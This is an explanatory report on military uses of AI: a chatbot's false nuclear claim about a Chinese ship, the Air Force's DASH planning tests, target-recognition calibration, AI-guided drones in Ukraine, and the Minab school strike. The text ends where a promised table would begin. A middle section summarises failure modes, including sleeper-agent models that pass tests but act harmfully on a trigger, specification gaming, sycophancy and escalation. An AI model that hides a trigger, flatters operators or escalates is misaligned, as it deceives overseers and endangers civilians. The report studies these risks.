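People caught the mistake late, by examining how the report's author had arrived at the claim. CNN's sources did not say what prompted the examination, and TechRadar notes that it is not known which checks the report had passed earlier. A boarding party could also have discovered the mistake by opening the containers, but by then armed Americans would have stopped a Chinese vessel.

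One late catch is weak evidence of how often such errors get through. The planned boarding gave officials a strong reason to look again, but they might never recheck a false report that led only to a week of extra surveillance. One of CNN's sources said similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not give a rate.

Officials described conditions that seem likely to cause more errors. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that they told CNN different parts of the government use different tools and safety standards, and there is no single standard for checking the tools' output. Several sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. The Indian Express reports that some intelligence officials also said the technology was adding to the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster.

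Even a low error rate matters when a system has many users. TechRadar reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had more than 1.3 million users within five months, and that they entered tens of millions of prompts. If one in every 100,000 prompts put a serious false claim into a document, 20 million prompts would produce 200 such documents, and reviewers who caught 95% of them would still miss ten. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promoted the platform as a way to research and format documents, which is what the analyst used AI to do, but The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether the analyst used GenAI.mil.

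### What staff gain from the tools

The main argument for language models in intelligence work is that agencies collect more than people can read. A CIA official told Fortune (2024) that the agency mainly used them to summarise, because no analyst could digest the daily flow of media and other open material. The agency's OSIRIS platform summarises this material and lets analysts ask questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. At the National Security Agency, other language technology identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, which helps analysts find the relevant communications among millions of intercepts.

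Unread documents cause errors too, though these rarely make the news. If a team can read 500 of 10,000 documents, and the one that matters could be anywhere in the pile, the team has a 5% chance of finding it. A tool that retrieved it 80% of the time would be much better, even if its summary were sometimes wrong, provided that an analyst then opened the document. The tool is safest when people use it to decide what to read, but in the ship case they used its answer as the evidence.

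According to The Maritime Executive, recent frontier models (the most capable ones) invent results less often than older and cheaper chatbots, though they still make mistakes. Because the analyst's chatbot is unknown, the incident can't show how a current frontier model would have handled the manifest. A drawback of lower error rates is that people who rarely find mistakes have less reason to keep looking for them.

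Intelligence agencies have not settled how to present what language models contribute to reports. The Cipher Brief reports that Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years and says that analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite its contributions. Agencies could partly solve the problem by linking every claim in a report to the passage that supports it and marking any inference that a model made. With those links and marks, an official reading about the ship could have seen at once that the nuclear finding came from a chatbot.

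### Tests of AI-generated battle plans

Staff also use AI to propose courses of action, which are plans for which forces should do what, when and by which route. The US Air Force has tested such software in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* describes a two-week event in which military personnel, companies and the Air Force's own developers built small programs to speed up decisions in fast-moving battles.

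DASH 2 followed in July. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, software developed in two weeks produced recommendations in less than ten seconds, generated 30 times more options than teams of people working alone, and was about as accurate. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software was about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of its plans would have worked and people would have to check them for the foreseeable future (Breaking Defense, 2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* identifies hallucinations as one of the problems.

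The volume of output makes checking difficult. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. In one case, 70% of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force said a single adjustment would have raised this to more than 90%. At 70%, 300 options would include 90 invalid ones, and at 90% they would still include 30. A battle manager who spent a minute on each of the 300 would need five hours. In practice, people would look only at the few that the software ranked highest, so the quality of the ranking would matter more than the number of options.

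The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems in DASH 3 generated plans in under a minute, accounting for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces. The best system's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said the team observed no hallucinations this time (Breaking Defense, 2026).

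These numbers are good evidence that software can beat people at this task under test conditions, but they probably overstate the typical advantage because they compare the best machine with ordinary human performance. The best of several competitors usually looks better than the average one. The human score is also surprisingly low for trained staff, which may reflect hard problems, time pressure or strict marking. The reported speeds are slightly inconsistent too, since the Air Force put the gain at "up to 90%", but going from 19 minutes to less than one is a reduction of about 95%.

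The Air Force refers broadly to AI systems and algorithms, so the results do not necessarily describe language models. The mention of hallucinations suggests that some of the tools included language models. Others may have used conventional methods to search for the best combination of aircraft, fuel and routes, and those tools would fail in other ways.

A test of tactical validity would also miss the most important error in the ship case, which was the false reason for boarding. A plan to board the ship could have passed such a test if it had enough fuel, suitable aircraft and a well-trained team. A realistic test would include some false reports in the inputs and measure how often the software, or the staff using it, noticed them.

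In the latest event that Henley (2026) describes, a member of the Space Force led a crew that worked with Air Force battle managers and software developers for two weeks. One aim was to validate a faster way for the military to acquire such tools.

### Failures that are harder to test for

Rosen and Anderson-Samways write about advisory systems built on frontier models. They accept that these systems can process more information, and faster, than human analysts can, and that this may give a decisive advantage in intense conflicts. But they worry that the software shapes the decision before anyone formally makes it. They list seven technical failure modes, the first three of which require an adversary.

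| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Data poisoning | An adversary corrupts the training data, and the model learns subtly wrong behaviour |
| Adversarial manipulation | An adversary feeds the system misleading inputs during operations, such as false sensor data |
| Sleeper agents | Someone tampers with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but harmfully when a trigger appears |
| Specification gaming | Training rewards the wrong thing, such as easily confirmed targets over important ones |
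| Goal misgeneralisation | A model trained to follow existing doctrine performs poorly against irregular tactics |
| Sycophancy | The system gives operators the answer they want |
| Escalation | The system recommends tactically effective actions without enough weight on the political consequences |

Sleeper agents are a particular problem for experiments such as DASH, because a tampered model could score 97% and still fail when its trigger appeared in a war. A model that tends to escalate could also pass these tests, since an aggressive plan can be tactically valid. Researchers have found that language models tend to escalate in simulated nuclear crises.

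The memo's evidence for these technical failures comes from experiments with frontier models, and it argues only that they could plausibly affect military systems. That evidence supports taking precautions but can't be used to estimate how often the failures would happen in service. The list has no separate entry for ordinary hallucination, although a false output with no known adversary behind it nearly led to the boarding of the Chinese ship.

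The institutional failures described in the memo fit that case better. Besides automation bias, they include confirmation bias, in which people accept an output because it matches what they already expected. A report of nuclear components in the Middle East may have seemed believable to officers during a war with Iran. The memo also warns that analysts may let the system do their reasoning and gradually lose the skill to work without it, which would make them less able to catch its mistakes.

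The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not cover systems that only analyse intelligence or recommend actions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems. They propose naming one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force, keeping readable records of how the system reached its output, and requiring people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage.

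Careful review reduces the percentage of time that the software saves. If checking a plan takes 15 minutes whoever wrote it, a human plan at the DASH 3 speed would take 34 minutes in all and a machine plan about 16. The software would still halve the total time, compared with a 95% saving on drafting alone. A commander in a hurry could get the full 95% saving only by skipping the check.

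## Recognising targets in sensor data

Intelligence reports and battle plans often start from images in which software has already labelled the vehicles, ships and people. The best-known American effort is Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 because its drones were filming more video than analysts could watch. Similar software now runs on small attack drones. If one of these drones loses its radio link, it will fly into whatever the software has picked, with no analyst able to reject a wrong label.

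### From pixels to an alert

A camera image reaches the software as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The software is usually a neural network, a learned model that combines neighbouring numbers into edges, edges into shapes, and shapes into a raw score for each label on its list. Infrared sensors record heat, so their images contain no colour, as Just Security's *The Machine Got it Wrong?* points out. This matters if an ambulance and an army truck differ only in their paint. Radar measures how strongly surfaces reflect radio waves. It works at night and through cloud, but a vehicle may appear as a few bright spots whose pattern changes with the viewing angle.

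The software then converts the raw scores into numbers that add up to 1. Suppose an object gets raw scores of 4 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "tractor". The usual conversion raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

score for "tank" = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e¹) = 0.84

The classifier gives "lorry" a score of 0.11 and "tractor" 0.04. Because the scores must add up to 1, an object that isn't on the list, such as a combine harvester, still gets one of the listed labels unless the developers include a category for "none of these".

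A threshold turns the score into an alert. In this invented example, a recogniser examines 100 tanks and 900 other vehicles.

| Alert if the "tank" score is at least | Tanks found | Tanks missed | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 35% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% |

An analyst with time to check 275 pictures may prefer the lowest setting, because it misses only five tanks and the analyst can discard the lorries. That setting would be reckless on a drone that attacks without a further check. The highest setting is safer there, but it misses half the tanks and still puts five other vehicles at risk. Only a better model or better images would reduce both missed tanks and false alarms.

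Video adds a complication because the software may score each frame separately. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, describes its early use in Somalia. The labels flickered on and off as the algorithms detected an object in one frame and lost it in the next, which would happen if the object's score hovered around the threshold. The software also flagged far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using it.

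### Why a score of 0.9 need not mean 90%

A recogniser is well calibrated if about 90% of the labels it scores at 0.9 are correct, as are about 60% of those it scores at 0.6. The conversion above doesn't guarantee this. If the raw scores double to 8, 4 and 2, the order of the labels stays the same, but the score for "tank" rises from 0.84 to 0.98. Training tends to inflate scores like this because a network that already labels every training image correctly can still improve its training result by scoring those labels even higher.

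Engineers can check the scores against a fresh set of images and shrink them until they match how often the recogniser is right. But this correction only holds for conditions like those in the set. Suppose they calibrate a recogniser on images in which half the vehicles are tanks, so that a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle is a tank. On a road where one vehicle in 20 is a tank, the same score means odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance, even if the vehicles look the same as they did in the images.

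Unfamiliar images can cause worse failures. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, but its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, so the failure began with the people who chose that data.

Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) suggests showing operators a margin of error next to the confidence score, such as 92% confidence with a calibration error of plus or minus 15 points. That would discourage blind trust, but the suggested margin comes from the training data and may be far too narrow for unfamiliar images. In the Air Force case, the gap was 65 points. In *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and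 aerial images for the US government, also writes that there is limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty.

### Where wrong labels come from

In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that Maven was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when American staff began using it to help the country in February 2022. The staff collected more satellite images and pressed their contractors to retrain the models overnight. The long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv provided examples, and the software started to find things. The initial problem was distribution shift, which people could correct quickly because they noticed it and had plenty of new images.

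Terrain causes similar trouble. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* that trees can confuse the software and that it can mistake puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles. Varied training data may not be enough to prevent such errors. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical model whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. As they repeatedly adjust the model to do better on those tests, it may get worse in the tropics without anyone noticing.

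The sensor's position also affects recognition. A tank that looks like a rectangle with a barrel from a satellite may look like a strip of metal behind a hedge from a low drone. Developers tried to adapt Maven's algorithms from satellite images to drones that would hunt Chinese ships. The software sometimes recognised a destroyer correctly, but sea spray on the lens of a small drone boat could interrupt the tracking. Manson concludes that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on these American drones, partly because the software was so difficult to fit to many different models.

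Camouflage mostly causes missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. He considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. Armies also modify their equipment, and Pierson warns that a model trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete. Secrecy rules often keep developers from seeing the new images they need for retraining.

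Decoys produce false positives. A recogniser that labels a dummy tank "tank" has classified the shape correctly, and the main consequence is usually a wasted weapon. Using decoys alongside camouflage makes the recogniser's threshold harder to set, because lowering it to find more tanks under netting also lets through cruder dummies. Comparing sensors can help, since a dummy may look like a tank on camera but lack the heat of an engine.

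Damage can cause a system to target a burnt-out tank again because it has kept enough of its outline, or to miss a working one because its twisted armour may no longer resemble anything in the training data. But Volkov said that AI targeting was most useful when the target was already burning and clearly visible. In one operation near Kharkiv, his team activated the AI only after the first hit.

The most dangerous confusion is between military and civilian objects. Just Security gives the examples of a child whose stick resembles a gun and farmers who carry real guns to protect livestock. In the farmers' case, the software may identify the gun correctly, and the mistake is treating everyone with a gun as a fighter, so more training pictures of guns would not help. A correct label may not be enough for vehicles either. Pierson notes that "tank" is often good enough for an analyst, but that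 targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. Even the exact model may not show whose side a tank is on, since several armies use the T-72. Small Wars Journal imagines a recogniser labelling an ally's T-72 hostile with 89% confidence.

### What the published accuracy figures show

The most frequently cited comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for the analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%.

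A single overall accuracy figure depends heavily on the mix of images. Software that got 30% of bad-weather images and 70% of clear ones right would score 60% overall if a quarter of the images showed bad weather, but 70% if all of them were clear. These figures also don't separate missed objects from false alarms.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a rate of about 80% for people, vehicles and types of building in video from one kind of drone, one week after the first combat trials began. This is higher than the later figure, but the categories are broad and the tests are not comparable, so the difference does not show that Maven got worse.

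More recent claims are favourable but vague. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving its models "to meet or exceed human" performance among the objectives that Maven has helped with. Pierson writes that analysts treat automation as advisory even when models outperform people working alone. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* finds that the platform built around these labels has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. None of the three gives an error rate, so they provide no replacement for the 60% figure, which is historical and probably too low for current models.

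### An analyst's screen and a drone without a link

CSIS explains that the Maven Smart System draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone video, and that people review the label. If the review works, a wrong box wastes a few seconds of the analyst's time. The software can also detect things that people miss. Manson describes a live operation in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had seen, and sceptics of the project began to change their minds.

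On a drone, the equivalent software often provides terminal guidance, which means steering during the last part of the flight. In the simplest version, the pilot flies towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, finds the closest match in each new frame, and steers the drone to keep that match in the centre. If jamming cuts the link to the pilot, the drone continues towards the target. A person has chosen the target, but the software can switch to a similar vehicle when dust or a tree blocks the view.

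In a more autonomous version, people choose an area and the software looks for targets there. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert on a drone that starts searching by itself after losing contact with its operator. The expert warns that an error on a long flight could endanger friendly troops or civilians. The recogniser's label replaces the pilot's choice of target in this case, and nobody can correct a wrong label.

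Both versions have appeared in the war. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 and still struck a Russian tank that a human had selected beforehand. Russia's V2U can choose and attack targets after launch, and late 2025 examples had no equipment for outside communication. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine's systems typically did not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target independently.

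In July 2026, a Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. McAuliffe writes that people picked the general area and software selected the final strike point. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators recovered an Nvidia computer module with readable object-recognition code from the wreckage. These accounts don't establish whether the software misidentified something civilian as a military target or found the kind of object it was designed to find. In either case, the people who sent the drone to that area share responsibility, so the attack was a human failure and possibly also a machine-learning failure.

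Once the link is gone, only the safeguards that people set before launch remain. One is a boundary, such as the human-drawn map that a Swedish drone relied on in Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Manson was told that American planners would accept more risk at sea, where a miss hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. This argument holds only if civilian ships have left the area and the planners know where their own vessels are.

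### What the war in Ukraine shows about terminal guidance

Jamming gave Ukraine a strong reason to automate the final approach. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that the hit rates of manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. In March 2025, Breaking Defense reported that AI-guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remotely controlled ones. Four times even the lower rate would be 120%, which is impossible, so the comparison must involve less successful pilots or heavier jamming. It still suggests that AI guidance has a large advantage in the conditions where pilots do worst.

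Euromaidan Press reported that by mid-2025 a pilot named Bohdan was calling AI guidance "raw, unfinished tech" that handled moving vehicles badly on uneven ground. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the developer Twist Robotics, said that large-scale use of AI-guided drones began in March 2024 but that interest had collapsed by June, after a company sold cheap kits without training and units configured them poorly. Because the failure was partly human, the software's own faults were harder to measure. Other Ukrainians pointed to fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot connected despite jamming, so the pilot can still correct mistakes.

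The technology improved quickly. In September 2026, Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones* described an official trial of drones from seven manufacturers. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Manufacturers needed at least two hits in three attempts to pass, and six of the seven did.

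Three attempts can't establish a hit rate. If a drone hits with probability *p*, its chance of passing is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

A drone that hits half the time would pass half the time, and one that hits 70% of the time would pass 78% of the time. The chance of at least six of the seven products passing would be about 6% if they all hit half the time and about 53% if they all hit 70% of the time. The trial is therefore good evidence that most of these drones could hit a moving vehicle, which pilots had doubted a year earlier. The published description does not mention decoys, camouflage or civilian vehicles near the target, so it gives no evidence about whether the drones would choose the wrong target.

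The ministry also said that AI-guided hits had risen tenfold since the start of 2026, but if launches rose tenfold as well, the hit rate would not have changed. A defence source said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, which are one-way attack drones, in three months, mostly with AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). A Russian Telegram channel put the Hornet's success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, but the figure is hard to use without a clear definition of success.

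Hit rates have a deeper limitation as evidence of recognition, because a drone that locks onto a farmer's lorry and destroys it might still be counted as a hit. To measure how often drones lock onto the wrong object, someone would have to establish afterwards what each drone struck, including those that lost their video link. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* describes a pilot's AI-assisted hit, about 20 kilometres away, on what "appeared to be" a Russian tank. For many strikes, it may be impossible to identify the target with more certainty than that.

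Longer detection ranges can also weaken the human check. Martyshchenko (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив»*, quotes someone praising AI that draws a box around a target a kilometre away, when the user may not see it. This helps with finding targets, but a user who can't see the object can't judge whether the box is right, and must wait for a clearer view or trust the software. Matviyuk's company requires an operator's command for the final strike, to protect civilians, but this only works if the link lasts until the operator can see enough to judge the target.

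### Would a machine make fewer mistakes than a tired soldier?

One argument for using software to recognise targets is that people miss things. Manson describes five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Software does not get bored or frightened, and it applies the same threshold at any hour. When a drone is jammed, there may be no soldier able to do the job instead, and without the software the armed drone would often crash somewhere at random.

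People were more accurate than the software in the 2024 figures, but those people were analysts, and the figures don't show how a soldier performs after three nights without sleep. If fatigue reduced human accuracy from 84% to 50%, software at 60% would do better. In snow, where Maven's accuracy fell below 30%, the tired soldier might still be more accurate. Without measurements of both under the same conditions, the claim that machines misidentify less often is plausible but unproven.

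A fair test would give the same images, with the same time limit, to rested soldiers, exhausted soldiers, the software, and soldiers using the software. The images should come from places and seasons the developers had not seen, and include decoys, wrecks, allied equipment and civilian vehicles in realistic proportions. The testers would fix the threshold for identifying a target beforehand and count missed targets separately from attacks on the wrong object. Otherwise, software with a high threshold could look safer simply because it attacked less.

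The test would also have to be large. A system that wrongly chooses a civilian object in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of making no such mistake in 300 independent cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 300 images would be weak evidence that the true error rate is much below 1%. Snow, forest and city streets would each need a separate trial, because performance in one is a poor guide to performance in the others.

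Even if soldiers and drones misidentified targets at the same rate, the risks would differ. Tired soldiers tend to make different mistakes at different times, whereas a thousand drones running the same model can all mistake the same kind of puddle for a vehicle. Small Wars Journal makes this point about networks in which every node runs the same model. Software has the advantage that developers can correct every copy once they find the fault, but they may have no evidence of it if the drones neither return nor send back video.

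## Building target lists from old or incomplete records

A naval headquarters doesn't move, so a missile crew can attack it using coordinates rather than software that recognises it from a moving drone. The commander needs a record of what stands at those coordinates. Analysts write many of these records years before a war, and one that was accurate when written can be wrong by the day of the attack.

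### From a database entry to a strike

American planners call a site selected in advance a deliberate target. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describes the usual steps leading to an attack on such a site. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, explains how Palantir's Maven Smart System has shortened parts of that process.

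| Stage | What people do | Where software comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Analysts record what a site is and where it stands | The old database often relies on manual input, and its replacement automates more of the work |
| Nomination | Planners propose sites that serve the aims of the operation | Maven merges more than 150 data inputs, suggests targets and helps rank them, and language models summarise documents |
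| Vetting | Officials look for newer images and for disagreement about what the site is | Remarks in unconnected databases may not reach them |
| Legal review | Lawyers examine whether the site is a lawful target | Lawyers see the information that has come through the earlier stages |
| Approval | A commander decides whether to strike and in what order | Maven helps match targets with weapons and fuel |
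| Last check | Reviewers look at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Software can compare old and new images if a reviewer notices something odd |

Most of these stages rely on the database entry. If the entry describes a building as part of a naval base, a lawyer will reasonably conclude that the building is a lawful target, and a planner who wants to cripple that navy will rank it highly. Even the final image comparison starts only if a reviewer already suspects a mistake, and someone looking at an old photograph has little reason to suspect one.

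Vetting is the stage most likely to expose an outdated entry, but American doctrine treats it as an "optional process", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, an earlier Bloomberg report. A former senior intelligence official said skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

### How records go out of date

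The official American target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s. GAO criticised its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020. The Pentagon already uses a more automated successor, MARS, but the full switch is years late, and in 2026 the authoritative data still came from MIDB. MIDB also holds the no-strike lists of places that forces must not attack. If analysts mistake a school for a barracks, the school stays on the target list and nobody adds it to the no-strike list.

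Records are often worst for places where nobody expects to fight. A former official told Bloomberg that in the mid-2010s some targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, American agencies began updating outdated records on several thousand targets there, and updating the critical information alone took more than a year.

Even slow change adds up. Suppose 2% of the military sites on a list pass into civilian use each year and nobody corrects the entries. After *n* years,

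share of entries that are wrong = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If 2% of the sites on a target list changed each year, 13% would have changed after seven years and 33% after 20. The real rate is unknown, and it is probably lower for missile silos than for offices on the edge of a town. But a planner who sees only the label can't tell which entries have changed.

### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on land that had been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls and new entrances separated the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school operated openly, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

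At least one American analyst noticed the changes and described them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the official target database, and the remark never reached military commanders. Other people reviewed the building several times over the following years without correcting the entry. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery that nobody had updated for seven years.

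In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was a high priority because it can disrupt shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old military label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. On 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds.

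Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg about several missed chances to prevent the strike. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets and assessing how they fitted the aims of an operation. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of this work in several minutes. That comparison is about preparing lists and doesn't include how long anyone spent verifying the Minab entry. US Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the strike, did vet targets before the war, so either the vetting missed the wrong label or the entry was never vetted.

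The Pentagon had also cut the staff who specialise in protecting civilians. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme, begun in 2022, that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of it in 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times, the cuts reduced several teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team from ten to one. The team did not review the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve it in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether a reviewer would have questioned this site.

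Some Centcom staff expected Maven itself to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The inquiry officials said this was one way people relied on the software too much. It is not clear why the staff expected this.

### The unpublished report and the death toll

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to investigate. The general began in March and submitted the results in April. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over the findings, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). CNN then reported that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

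The inquiry's findings were still secret on 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case in Newsweek, and there was no sign of a release by early December. The public therefore knows about the inquiry only through anonymous officials. UN investigators, who have published their own conclusions, found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime and wrote that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". President Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to establish what happened.

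Published death tolls range from about 150 to nearly 200. The highest counts of children came from early reports and from Iran's government. On 4 March, UN experts citing other reports put the number of children killed at more than 160, according to TimesLIVE (2026). An Iranian foreign ministry spokesperson spoke of 168 "little angels", Middle East Eye reported. But Allam cites Iranian health officials who put the total, including adults, at more than 165. The three numbers are so close that the UN experts and the spokesperson probably counted all the dead as children.

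Amnesty International later reported 156 dead, including 120 children, and O'Connor gives the same figures. Most of the adults were teachers. Bloomberg's June report estimated that 120 children were among "nearly 200" dead, while its later report gave at least 123 children among "more than 150". The higher total has no breakdown to support it, so 156 is the best available figure, although *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, a Romanian news report by Știrile ProTV, notes that Amnesty relied on Iranian data that could not be independently verified.

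### Bad records or too much trust in software?

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. A Palantir spokesperson similarly told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The dates support this view, because the school already had its own walls and entrances in 2017, the year the Pentagon launched Project Maven.

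The inquiry officials agree that the record was out of date. They argue that haste, staff cuts and overreliance on AI then removed chances to catch the error. This is compatible with what Albergotti's sources say, since the error arose from bad records and reached the missile crew because checks were weak. Correcting the record in 2019 or checking it properly in 2026 could have saved the children.

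The inquiry officials are the better witnesses about the checks because they examined this particular strike. Albergotti published on 18 March, and his sources mostly described what reviewers would normally have done. Still, motives may have shaped all of these accounts, since officials may prefer to share the blame with a contractor, and the contractor wants to keep selling its product.

Neither account provides evidence that a machine-learning model labelled the school a military building. The strike is best classified as a failure of people and ordinary databases, and reliance on a platform containing machine learning probably made that failure worse.

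The staff's belief about Maven shows how software can weaken a check it was never meant to perform. Suppose careful staff catch 80% of stale entries, so 20% get through. If a program then caught 80% of the remainder, only 4% would get through. But if the staff wrongly believe that such a program exists, they may check less carefully and let 50% through. This would be an unusual kind of automation bias, because the staff would be trusting the absence of a warning from a system that doesn't check for stale entries.

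Contracts may not prevent this. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon work told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data in Maven. They added that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contracts say.

### Could more AI have caught the mistake?

According to Albergotti, AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than the current human-led systems. This argument is convincing for simple checks. A program could look up each target's coordinates on a public map and alert a person if it found a school there. Some targeting experts hope for checks like this, and the Pentagon introduced a similar AI project in June 2026.

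After the strike, Palantir also added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Centcom staff had expected Maven to do this already, which was evidently possible, but nobody had built the functions before the strike.

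Reviewers could manage the extra alerts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 entries are stale, and a program catches nine of them, misses one, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. Reviewers would have about 59 alerts to examine. At 15 minutes each, that would take one person about 15 hours, or a team of eight less than two.

Showing recent photographs to a general-purpose AI model looks less reliable. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, gave several models satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials, more often than any other model. Știrile ProTV gives the count as 22 of 32 and reports that OpenAI's models never marked the school when researchers asked ordinary questions about the images, but did so in 28% to 41% of trials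 when researchers presented the task as a game.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the test assessed image recognition and not the model's competence in a real operation, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. The task did differ from checking a target list, because Vals asked the models to find targets, which encourages them to mark something, and did not ask whether a building's use had changed. The test is also not evidence that any of these models contributed to the real strike. But it suggests that replacing the seven-year-old images with new ones might not have been enough, because many models chose the school even with recent images.

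### A longer list at the same error rate

Faster planning makes longer target lists possible, and the number of wrong strikes grows with the list:

wrong strikes = targets × share of entries that are wrong × share of wrong entries that nobody catches

The table gives the expected number of wrong strikes for three lengths of list, assuming 1% of entries are wrong. The longest list has 13,000 targets, the number O'Connor reports for the first month of the war.

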